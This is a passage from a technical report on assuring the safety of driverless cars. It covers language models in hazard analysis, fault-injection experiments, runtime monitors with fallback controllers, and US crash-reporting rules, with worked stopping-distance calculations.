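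The researchers also varied their instructions to ChatGPT for 38 commands in the electricity system. When they asked for each element of an STPA entry, the proportion of correct answers was 6 percentage points higher than when they gave general advice on how to answer, but ChatGPT found 1.5 fewer correct unsafe commands per question. Fewer wrong answers save the engineers time, but a missed hazard can do more harm than a wrong answer that an engineer deletes.

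A much larger test used the risk assessment that ISO 26262 requires for malfunctions in cars. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A table converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D (the strictest), or into "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such assessments from industrial projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them.

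The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the safety level, on a scale that gives rare and common levels equal weight. A few simple rules scored 0.171, which beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions. By comparison, two engineers who reviewed the labels independently agreed about 90% of the time. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for describing how the danger arises was only 0.2 out of 1. The models often left out details such as a bend or a slippery road.

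In one case, a person was crossing the road 33 m ahead of a car that was slowing from 40 km/h. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid an accident and chose level B. The model classified the situation as hard to control and assigned level D. If we ignore the malfunction, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² would stop in about 27 m, which supports the experts' judgment.

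That mistake erred on the side of caution, but others understated the risk. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly rated 41% of the cases at levels A to C as QM, up from 15%. An engineer who trusted those ratings would drop the special safety requirements for real hazards. All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, an engine or motor that drives the car forward when it should not, so the models might do better or worse on other malfunctions.

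### Can a list of hazards be complete?

Software can make part of the list complete. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) creates four empty entries for each command, one for each way the command could be unsafe. A language model must fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system.

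However, the list is complete only for the commands in the control structure, and the language model writes that structure freely. If it leaves out the remote staff who help a stranded car, the tool creates no entries for their instructions. Each entry must also describe the circumstances in which the command is unsafe, and these are unlimited even though a command can go wrong in only four ways. FMEA and fault trees have the same limitation. An engineer can check that every part has a row, or that every branch has an end, but not that the parts list or the tree includes everything that matters.

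Engineers can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by comparing two lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked. With duplicates merged, the FMEA list for the braking system contained 19 hazards, and the STPA analyst had already found 11 of them, or 58%. The STPA list had 22 hazards. If those were 58% of all hazards, the total is 22 / 0.58 ≈ 38. The two lists together contain 30, so about eight are on neither.

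This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that each analyst was as likely to find one hazard as another, but obvious hazards tend to appear in both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. The calculation also leaves out hazards that neither method could reveal. The result depends, too, on which entries count as the same hazard. When Tetteh and colleagues compared lists from different language models, matching entries by meaning instead of shared words raised the overlap by 43 to 61 percentage points for most types of entry.

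Defenders of these methods reply that a structured list need not be complete to be useful. Larwood and colleagues argue more modestly that using several sets of questions together forces analysts to challenge assumptions they did not know they had. One entry can also lead to a requirement that covers many causes. For example, requiring that the car always be able to stop within the distance it can see protects people when visibility is reduced by darkness, fog, a dirty lens or a cause nobody listed, provided that the car can accurately estimate how far it can see.

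Several of the failures described earlier support the defenders, because existing methods could have revealed them. A single faulty sensor, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, belongs in an FMEA row. An STPA of Cruise's taxi would have included the question of when pulling over could be dangerous. A better method might not have helped in these cases, since somebody still had to ask the question and act on the answer.

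The defenders are right that the analysis helps with design, because every hazard an engineer finds and removes makes the car safer. Assurance is harder, because a claim that the car will rarely kill anyone also depends on the hazards nobody found. To estimate how many hazards were missed, researchers would need to keep the lists engineers wrote before a system entered service and compare them with the failures that followed. The experiments by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Sulaman and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all compared analysts' answers with those of other analysts instead.

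## What does fault injection show about a system's failures?

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, in a simulator or on real equipment, and observe its effects. The faults usually come from a hazard analysis such as FMEA, which records what engineers expect each fault to do. Injection can show that a listed fault does more or less harm than expected, but it cannot reveal a fault that nobody listed.

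### How an injection works

An experiment has five steps:

1. Run the system without a fault and record what it does. Engineers call this the golden run.
2. Choose a fault, including its type, where it enters, what triggers it, how long it lasts and how severe it is.
3. Repeat the run with the fault.
4. Compare the two recordings.
5. Classify the outcome.

The golden run can also save time. The tool in *ProFIPy* (2020) uses it to find code that a test never reaches, and injects no faults there because they would have no effect.

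ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for testing cars' electronics. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) defines common sensor faults as changes to a healthy signal h(t). The table shows five of them applied to the measured distance to a person standing 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s.

| Fault | Faulty signal | Distance the software receives |
|---|---|---|
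| Gain | g × h(t) | 36 m, if g is 1.2 |
| Offset | h(t) + b | 35 m, if b is 5 m |
| Stuck value | b | 30 m, however close the car gets |
| Delay | h(t − τ) | 36 m, if τ is half a second |
| Lost data | nothing, with a set probability | None |

In the mildest case, the fault changes nothing that matters. The software may also detect the fault and recover, or it may crash. If the fault changes an output without raising an alarm, engineers call this silent data corruption. The car may still stay safe, because a later step can correct the error.

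### A pedestrian who disappears

The car travels at 12 m/s and needs 18 m to stop, including the 6 m it covers during its half-second reaction time. In the golden run, the software detects a person standing in the road 30 m ahead, and the car reacts at once and stops 12 m short. An engineer repeats the run but deletes the person from the software's list of tracked objects at the moment of detection, then restores the track after a set time.

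The car keeps its speed while the track is missing. If the loss lasts L seconds, the person is 30 − 12L metres away when the track returns. The car can still stop if

30 − 12L ≥ 18, so L ≤ 1.0 s

| Track missing for | Distance when it returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 24 m | Stops in time |
| 1.0 s | 18 m | Just stops in time |
| 1.25 s | 15 m | Hits the person at 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 12 m | Hits the person at 8.5 m/s (31 km/h) |
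| 2.0 s | 6 m | Hits the person at 12 m/s (43 km/h) |

After a 1.5-second loss, the car covers 6 of the remaining 12 m before its brakes act. It then brakes at 6 m/s² over the last 6 m, so its speed at impact is √(12² − 2 × 6 × 6), or about 8.5 m/s.

The fault's trigger matters as much as its duration. If the software had registered the person at 40 m and then lost the track for the same 1.5 seconds, the car would have stopped within the remaining 22 m.

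An average detection score doesn't show any of this. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, and two detectors each miss 15 of 1,000 test images of people, so both score 98.5%. The first misses single images scattered through the test, so it never loses anyone for more than a moment. The second misses 15 in a row, and those 1.5 seconds are long enough to cause the collision in the table. A third detector that missed 50 scattered images would score 95%, but it would be safer in this situation than the second.

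### Where the fault enters

Engineers can inject a fault anywhere between the sensors and the wheels. The choice determines what they can learn.

| Level | Example | What the test can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A flipped bit in a processor | Whether the computer and software absorb the error | How the car copes with larger errors, if most flips do nothing |
| Sensor signal | Missing camera images | Whether perception copes with bad data | Whether real dirt or glare produces such data |
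| Perception output | A missing pedestrian | Whether the planner copes with a false picture of the road | Whether any sensor fault produces that picture |
| Command | Full throttle instead of braking | Whether the car can recover in the available time and space | How the command came to be wrong |

In a learned component, the size of an input error poorly predicts the size of the output error. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network that estimates a battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. They fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and repeated this for 62 bits of each input.

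Fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data the most of the three kinds of data, but caused the smallest errors in the estimated charge. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors. Eight of the bits were already 1 throughout the discharge, so fixing them at 1 had no effect. An engineer who tested only those faults might have concluded that the network was robust.

### From random faults to chosen ones

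*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), first presented at a workshop in 2018, describes an early tool for injecting faults into driverless cars at several of these levels. In the tests, a neural network steered a car through a simulated city using a single front camera. The researchers could corrupt the camera images, the computer hardware, the network's internal values, or the timing of messages. Traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly when they delayed the network's commands by up to 30 images, or two seconds, in which a car at 12 m/s travels 24 m. They described these results as preliminary.

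Their next tool, DriveFI, addressed the problem that most random faults have no notable effect. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They first injected 2,400 random bit flips into the graphics processor that ran DriveAV. About 1.9% silently changed the commands to the car, about 7% made the software crash or hang, and none made the simulated car unsafe. By the failure-free bound, this shows only that fewer than about one in 800 such faults would make the car unsafe in the scenarios they tested.

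The software recovered because new sensor data soon replaced the corrupted values, several sensors provided overlapping information, and the controller smoothed out sudden changes. A single corrupted output at a random moment caused no hazards either. The car became unsafe in a few runs where the fault lasted for many images in a row, for example when full throttle replaced the software's command for 30 images.

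To find single faults that could cause harm, the researchers looked for moments when the car had little room to spare. They defined its safety margin as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

The researchers considered 41 kinds of fault at each of 2,400 moments, or 98,400 candidate faults per scenario. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days, so they instead trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the software's variables influence one another, on runs with and without faults. The network predicted the car's motion just after each candidate fault, and the researchers calculated the new safety margin from that prediction.

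In three Apollo scenarios, this method picked 561 faults in four hours. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) made the car leave its lane or come within 1 m of an obstacle ahead. All 460 occurred at 68 of the 7,200 moments. Typically, the fault deleted a pedestrian the software had just registered, or made the car accelerate when it had just started to brake. As in the example with the lost track, the same fault a few seconds earlier might have been harmless.

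By contrast, about 5,000 random injections over several weeks found no hazards. This comparison somewhat overstates the guided method's advantage, because the random injections included other kinds of fault, such as the bit flips in DriveAV. The 460 dangerous faults are about one in 640 of all the candidates in the three scenarios, so 5,000 random picks from that list should have found about eight.

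The reported speed-up of 3,690 times also leaves out the 54 hours needed to simulate the chosen faults. With those hours included, the speed-up is still about 250 times. Nobody knows how many dangerous faults the method missed, because the researchers did not simulate all the candidates it rejected. As with other guided searches, the 82% is the share of chosen faults that proved dangerous, so it does not measure how often the system would fail.

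The injections also showed which safeguards helped. DriveAV performed better than Apollo when a fault deleted an obstacle, partly because it had a separate neural network that detected drivable road. That network could report that the road was blocked even if the list of obstacles was wrong.

### False pictures of a junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected faults only into the information that passes from perception to control. They call the false perceptions "hallucinations", whatever caused them. In their simulation, a driverless car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way approached from the left. The driverless car estimated when there would be a gap in the traffic and adjusted its speed to cross then.

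The researchers analysed 8,695 ordinary runs and 9,661 with injected effects. Both sets included normal sensor errors. The injected runs covered 200 combinations of effect, setting, probability and persistence. Overall, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high in the injected runs. The published regression implies that collisions occurred in about 1.3% of ordinary runs and 3.9% of injected runs.

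| Injected effect | Odds of a collision, compared with ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| An existing car is missing | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 times |
| Positions are rotated | 2.52 times |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 times |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |

Effects varied widely around these averages. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Rotating the other cars' positions by 25° to the right raised the odds about sevenfold, while none of the rotations to the left had a detectable effect. Collisions were rarer than in ordinary runs when the injected fault removed the third car in the line or added a false one. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such patterns to this junction and its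 traffic, so the ranking in the table might change elsewhere.

They also report that the injected effects reduced the average smallest distance to another car from 8.62 m to 7.02 m. The faults probably did not cause all of this reduction. In runs where an effect had a 1% chance of being active, the distance fell by 1.62 m, slightly more than in runs with a 25% chance. In half of the 1% conditions, the software set at the start whether the effect would be present for the whole run, so about 99% of those runs should have contained no fault. The fault-injection runs may have differed from the ordinary runs in some other way.

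The collision results are more believable because they do depend on the fault probability. The odds of a collision showed no detectable change at fault probabilities of 1% or 5%, then rose steadily to 8.5 times the ordinary level at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults became active.

### What have language models added?

Ordinary simulation can miss faults that depend on the car's own computer. Hardware-in-the-loop testing simulates the road but runs the driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry. Writing these tests takes a lot of work, and *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to do some of it. An engineer supplies an existing driving scenario and describes the fault's type, timing and severity. The model then writes a program that runs the scenario with that fault's effects.

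Yuan and Kurdahi used 600 combinations of scenario and fault to develop the model and another 200 to test it. For a driving system with separate perception, planning and control, 96% of the generated programs compiled, and 93% of those ran to the end. Without the extra training, 68% compiled, and 81% of those ran to the end. The extra training therefore raised the share of usable tests from about 55% to 89%.

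They also checked whether generated tests showed the same weaknesses as tests engineers had written by hand. The table shows how often the car completed its task when some camera images were missing.

| Manoeuvre | By hand, 1% missing | By hand, 10% missing | Generated, 1% missing | Generated, 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 88.8% | 99.6% | 86.2% |
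| Overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% | 94.8% | 62.3% |

Overtaking was by far the most vulnerable manoeuvre in both sets of tests. Their results differed most where failures were most common, with a failure rate of about 38% in the generated tests compared with 45% in the other set. In both sets, bit flips did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception. This makes sense because nothing after the controller can correct a bad command.

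Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the model prepares tests for each type of fault in ten minutes instead of 12 hours, which is 72 times as fast. The tests themselves run no faster, so a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 types of fault would take an estimated 203 hours instead of 440, or about half as long.

Abboush and colleagues used language models for an earlier step, turning written safety requirements into fault tests. On 134 requirements, the best model scored 88% at deciding whether each one concerned a sensor or an actuator, and 97.5% at choosing which sensors should fail. Both are F1 scores, which penalise wrong answers and omissions. However, the researchers gave the model a list of five sensors and fixed the types of fault in advance, and an engineer chose when each fault would start.

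That last choice can determine the result. In one of their hardware tests, the accelerator pedal signal arrived late. The system tolerated the delay during the first two minutes, but later in the same drive the engine speed deviated unacceptably.

The evidence so far is that language models save labour. Neither study shows a model generating a kind of fault that engineers had not already described, or finding a dangerous failure that hand-written tests had missed.

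### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

A system may survive every injected fault and still fail on the road, because the real faults may be different. Research on ordinary software offers some evidence for this concern. *Fault Injection based Failure Analysis of three CentOS-like Operating Systems* (2022) reports 70 real bugs that its fault injection could not simulate. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) explains that an injected fault must be a realistic change to the program in a realistic place, become active under realistic conditions and cause a realistic failure. A fixed catalogue of faults makes tests easy to repeat, but it may miss faults that depend on their context.

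Researchers can check whether injected faults resemble real bugs if they have a record of real bugs. *IBIR* (2020) compares sets of software tests that catch a real bug with sets that miss it. If the sets that catch the bug also catch more of the injected faults, those faults are a useful substitute for it. The driving studies do not make a comparable check against failures on the road. Nascimento and colleagues mention real incidents in which cars failed to detect obstacles, but say that these do not validate their ranking.

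Even a realistic fault can have unrealistic consequences in a simulator. For example, the equations that DriveFI used to choose faults leave out skidding, although a car that brakes late on a wet road may well skid.

The best reply to the critics is that engineers can inject the effect of a fault instead of its cause. The software may lose track of a pedestrian because of dirt on the lens, a loose cable, an overloaded processor, or a coat unlike any in the training data. Deleting the pedestrian's track tests how the planner responds to the loss, whatever caused it. This weakens the first form of the claim, since a model can include the effects of a cause that its designers never considered.

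Jha, Banerjee and colleagues describe a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed another one that the Tesla recognised too late. They attribute this to a flaw in the design of the perception software, but point out that a temporary fault could cause the same delay. In the physical test at GoMentum Station that ended in a collision, Apollo similarly failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

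But engineers still have to list the effects to inject. In the Tempe crash, the sensors kept detecting the woman, and the software lost only the history of her movement. To reproduce this, the engineers would have had to think of an effect in which a person stays visible but seems to the software to have just appeared. A test that hid the person completely for a second and then restored the full track would not have reproduced it.

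Another limit is that one cause can produce several effects at once. For example, heavy rain could hide the person for 0.8 seconds, starting at a distance of 30 m, and also reduce the car's braking from 6 to 4 m/s².

| Injected effect | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Track lost for 0.8 s | Stops 2.4 m short |
| Weaker brakes | Stops 6 m short |
| Both | Hits the person at 5.4 m/s (19 km/h) |

An engineer who injected these effects one at a time would conclude that the car could handle the rain. Testing every combination is rarely practical. DriveFI's 41 kinds of fault form 820 pairs, and simulating each pair at each of the 2,400 moments would take about 34 years for one scenario. Engineers therefore have to think about causes again to work out which effects are likely to occur together.

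Fault injection also does little to reveal failures that happen without any fault during the run. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater had detected the water and slowed down, so there was no faulty signal to inject. If a simulator had included the flood, the fault-free golden run would have shown the dangerous behaviour, and an engineer who used that run as the standard for correct behaviour would have counted driving into the water as normal. Engineers therefore need to check the golden run against what the car ought to do before they compare injected runs with it.

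Finally, fault injection can show that a fault is dangerous, but not how often it occurs. In the lost-track example, it shows that a loss of 1.5 seconds can kill someone. To estimate the risk, engineers must multiply the probability of each fault by the probability that it leads to harm, and injection provides only the second. For the first, they need records of how often cars on the road lose track of people, for how long, and at what distance.

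## Can monitoring and incident reports correct a model after deployment?

Cars in service generate the records that fault injection lacks. Onboard software can use them to check the model's assumptions while the car drives, and engineers can use them to correct the model after an incident.

### Turning an assumption into a check

A runtime monitor is a program that compares a system's behaviour in operation with its engineers' assumptions. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose extracting these assumptions from the safety case and storing them in a form the machine can check. The machine would also store a description of how each component should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the software can treat the sensor as faulty and either ignore it or alert an operator.

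Engineers first have to express each assumption as something the car can measure. The table lists these measurements for the proof that the car stops for a person.

| Assumption | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The car reacts within half a second | Time from detection to braking | A person the software never detects |
| The brakes deliver 6 m/s² | Measured braking against commanded braking | A slippery road, until the car brakes hard |
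| The person stands still | Change in the person's measured position | A person who starts walking when it is too late to stop |

### A simple controller in reserve

A failed check is useful only if the car can respond to it. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when a monitor finds that safety is at risk. For example, a learned planner might drive, with a short program in reserve that keeps the car in its lane and brakes. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the short program, but not the planner.

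The takeover must also finish in time:

detection time + switching time + time for the safe manoeuvre < time until the hazard arrives

Suppose the car has drifted into the opposite lane and a truck will reach it in 4 seconds. If steering back takes 2.5 seconds, detection and switching must take less than 1.5 seconds.

Braking delays the hazard's arrival, which makes the last point at which braking would still succeed easier to work out. At 12 m/s, a car whose brakes deliver 6 m/s² needs 12 m to stop.

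| Distance to the person when the problem starts | Time available for detection and switching | Outcome if they take 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.5 s | Stops 12 m short |
| 20 m | 0.67 s | Stops 2 m short |
| 15 m | 0.25 s | Hits the person at 6 m/s (22 km/h) |

In the last row, the monitor is right but too late.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Engineers who write checks by hand may forget one. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, derives the checks from the proved model instead. It turns the model's definition of possible state changes into a formula about two successive measurements, with a proof that whenever the formula holds, the model allows the change from the first to the second. As long as every step passes, the safety proof applies to what the car did.

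For the car approaching a stop sign, the formula has two main parts. The first requires the car to decide either to brake or to accelerate with enough room left. The second requires its new speed and the distance travelled to match the model's equations.

The formula also requires the obstacle's position, m, to stay the same, because m appears in the safety property and nothing in the model changes it. A monitor derived from the model can therefore detect a mismatch when the person walks towards the car, even though the model includes no walking people and nobody had listed the assumption that the obstacle stands still. This is evidence against the strict form of the claim that models miss whatever their designers left out.

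Measurements never match a formula exactly, so engineers have to allow some tolerance. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between measurements taken a tenth of a second apart. If the tolerance is 30 cm, every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check, and the monitor has to compare measurements more than 0.2 seconds apart to detect that the person is moving.

The wet road is a harder case. When the car brakes, its speed falls by 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of 0.6, and the check fails whether the cause is rain, oil or worn tyres. But the car is already braking as hard as it can, so the simple controller cannot slow it any faster. Mitsch and Platzer also derive a check that looks ahead and rejects a decision if a disturbance of limited size could make it unsafe. Engineers must choose that limit in advance, so they must still assume how slippery a road can get.

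### A driver who presses both pedals

A proof gets easier as engineers assume more about the environment. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) studied a cruise control program that receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating.

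These inputs have 16 combinations. An engineer might exclude those in which the driver presses both pedals, because that seems unlikely. If the program crashes only in that case, the proof still succeeds, but the deployed program crashes the first time a driver presses both.

Ferrando and colleagues write the assumptions once and use them to generate both the environment for the proof and the monitor for the real system. Any behaviour that the proof excluded then triggers the monitor.

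If the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe, 10 of the 16 combinations remain. Under these assumptions, the model checker in the experiment needed 355 states and less than five minutes, compared with 949 states and about 20 minutes for all 16 combinations.

They then changed the program so that it always obeyed the driver. The proof now failed when all 16 combinations were allowed, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. It still succeeded with the restricted set. In a simple motorway simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions could cause a crash, and the monitor logged the broken assumption when this happened.

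The experiment tested unsafe acceleration, not the two pedals, and the monitor only logged the problem. For a deployed system, Ferrando and colleagues recommend handing control to a person or a failsafe. During testing, engineers can use the log to revise the assumption and repeat the proof.

### Commands that are safe but wrong

A driving-safety monitor may accept a command that makes the mission fail. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) injected faulty commands that made a simulated car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of its fuel budget. Their monitor predicts the effects of each command several steps ahead. If any predicted step is unsafe or makes the mission impossible to complete, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

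They ran 108 simulated trips with each of six set-ups, using the same traffic and faults. The table shows four of them.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Impossible missions detected | Fallbacks per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules and driving safety, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

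The Simplex monitor scored zero on detection because it had no mission rules. This is unsurprising, but it illustrates the general limit that a monitor can't check rules it hasn't been given. The new monitor had rules for exactly the types of fault that Tsai and Hariri injected, so its 59% score doesn't show how it would handle a type of fault that nobody had defined.

The third row illustrates the timing condition. That monitor detected 41% of the impossible missions and triggered the fallback about 30 times per trip, but the car using it completed no more missions than the car with no monitor. It was often too late to recover by the time a rule was visibly broken.

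Tsai and Hariri examined 30 trips that failed despite the new monitor. The fallback controller activated in all 30 but didn't save the mission. In 24 trips the car also failed on driving safety, and 21 trips took place in dense traffic. Detection was late or missing in nine trips. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness was the fallback controller, not the monitor. A test of different prediction lengths supports this. When the monitor predicted one step ahead, it detected 97% of future problems, but the car completed only 52% of its missions. With four steps, the monitor detected 86% of problems and the car completed 72% of its missions.

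On trips without faults, the monitor also rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. The test probably included very few trips, since the rejection rate did not rise or fall steadily with prediction distance and the mission completion rates are all multiples of about one sixth.

### What monitors miss

A monitor checks only what somebody has specified, directly or through a model. When Waymo's car detected floodwater and drove on slowly, a monitor based on a requirement to slow down would have found no violation. Broad checks work better, as when Cruise's taxi stopped because the motion of its wheels did not match the car's movement.

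A monitor can also be wrong for the same reason as the system it checks. Suppose a speed sensor reads 10% low, showing 12 m/s when the car is travelling at 13.3. The car needs 21.5 m to stop, but a monitor that uses the same reading will calculate 18 m and accept a gap of 20 m. A separate speed calculation based on satellite positions would reveal the error. Fisher and colleagues say this kind of fault, where a sensor delivers wrong data at the right rate, is often harder to detect than a sensor that slows down. To detect a pedestrian the camera has missed, the monitor needs another way of perceiving the road, which raises the same problem that Bloomfield and Rushby identified with guards.

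Simplex also needs a safe state to switch to. An aircraft cannot stop in flight. A car usually can, but a stopped car may be a hazard, for example if it is in an ambulance's path. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some had blocked ambulances or driven into active emergency scenes.

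In the workshop slides *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur*, Fisher (2023) argues that engineers must verify the recovery mechanism thoroughly and work out how each failure affects the assumptions behind their other proofs. For example, if a car loses its camera and continues on its laser scanner alone, a proof that relied on the camera's range no longer applies.

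### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks ten images a second and random noise makes the check fail on 1% of them. A car that switched to its fallback after one failed check would switch every ten seconds on average. If it waited for three failures in a row, it would switch about once every 28 hours. Waiting delays the fallback by 0.2 seconds, in which a car moving at 12 m/s travels 2.4 m.

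Even then, a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have more than 1,000 false alarms daily. The real number could be far higher, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, whereas a single shadow might cause ten failures in a row. Each unnecessary stop annoys passengers, blocks traffic and risks a rear-end collision.

Waiting longer before acting on an alarm reduces unnecessary stops but leaves less time to respond to a real emergency. Uber introduced a one-second delay because of false alarms, and at the speed of its car in Tempe, a car travels 20 m in that time. Engineers choosing a monitor's threshold therefore need to know, besides its detection rate, how often the monitored assumption fails, how much time is left when it does, and how much harm an unnecessary stop causes.

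### From an incident back to the model

Monitors limit the harm from a wrong model but leave the model wrong. To correct it, engineers have to work back from the incident.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at low speed after losing track of him for 1.5 seconds. The engineers save the sensor data, the commands and the exact software version. They can then replay the data through that version to see whether it loses the pedestrian again, much as Fremont and colleagues did with data from their track test.

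A replay's recorded images show only what the car saw on the path it actually took. If the repaired software would have braked earlier, the later images no longer apply, so engineers need a simulation in which the view changes with the car's movements. They should run the old software in it first. If the old software avoids the pedestrian, the simulation is missing something that mattered, and if the new software also avoids the pedestrian, that is not evidence that the repair works.

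Once the reconstruction reproduces the failure, engineers can vary it. They might change the man's clothing, his distance and the light, to find out whether they are dealing with one odd case or a whole class of them. The results should then lead to several changes:

- The hazard list gains an entry for a track that disappears and returns.
- The simulator gains the conditions that caused the loss, with a duration based on the log.
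- Every later software release has to pass the reconstructed case and its variations.
- The monitor gains a check for people who vanish from the list of tracked objects without leaving the scene.

The assurance case needs the most attention. Suppose it claimed that the software never loses a pedestrian within 30 m for more than half a second. That claim is now false, and every claim that rests on it, including the claim that the car stops in time, has lost its support. Until the engineers have a fix, they could limit the car's speed. To stop for a person 30 m away after losing them for 1.5 seconds, with the usual half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², the car would have to travel at about 37 km/h instead of 43.

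This process turns an unanticipated failure into a known one. It does not show how common the failure is, because one incident is too few to estimate a rate and the engineers assume the probabilities of the variations they simulate.

### The American crash-reporting order

A company can learn from its own logs, but other companies and the public depend on what it reports. In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the reporting rules since June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system was active at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

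| Crash with an automated driving system | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing | Within five days of learning of it |
| Less serious, with damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less serious, with smaller damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
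| Less serious, with smaller damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report |

Makers of driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under human supervision must report only the most serious crashes. The five-day rule applies to these crashes unless towing is the only consequence.

The order names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The agency expects reports of about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance. It estimates that three quarters of reports take its staff about 15 minutes each to review, which is enough time to choose which crashes to investigate but not to reconstruct one.

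The order lasts until April 2028. NHTSA said in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it would keep the order in its current form for now and was planning a permanent regulation.

NHTSA's crash data leave out much of what an engineer would need to correct a model. According to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. Companies must also report crashes before they have verified the facts. Makers of driver-assistance systems may never hear of some crashes, because many cars with these systems are privately owned and send back little data. A company whose cars send back more data can therefore appear to have more crashes.

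Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields in an incident report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. Another developer would need the last two to decide whether its own hazard list has the same gap.

The order's largest omission comes from its definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact. This leaves out cases where a car passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed lane or blocks an ambulance without a collision. When some commenters asked for changes to what companies must report, NHTSA replied that near-miss reports would increase the burden on industry and that the order is an early-warning mechanism. NHTSA also relies on complaints and news reports, and manufacturers must separately report safety defects.

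That defence of the order is reasonable for finding defective vehicles but less convincing for correcting models, because a near miss can have the same cause as a crash. If a fault leads to 100 near misses for every collision, engineers who study only collisions will usually learn of it much later. Operators can find near misses in their own logs, but the order gives competitors no access to them.

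### Did the repair work?

A failure can continue even after it is reported and the software is changed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents in NHTSA's review happened after Waymo's school-bus update.

If the cars had the update installed, this shows that it did not end the problem, though it may have made incidents less frequent. The cars ran the faulty software for about three months, and the period since the repair is almost four times as long. If there had been 12 incidents in the first period and 20 in the second, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 4 to about 1.7. The fleet also grew, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

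Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, but that count could understate how often its cars illegally pass school buses. Those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally, before and after the update. Suppose the share was one in 50 before the update and the target is one in 500. By the failure-free bound, 1,500 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars had met the target. A large fleet could record that many encounters fairly quickly during term time, and its engineers could stage some on a track.

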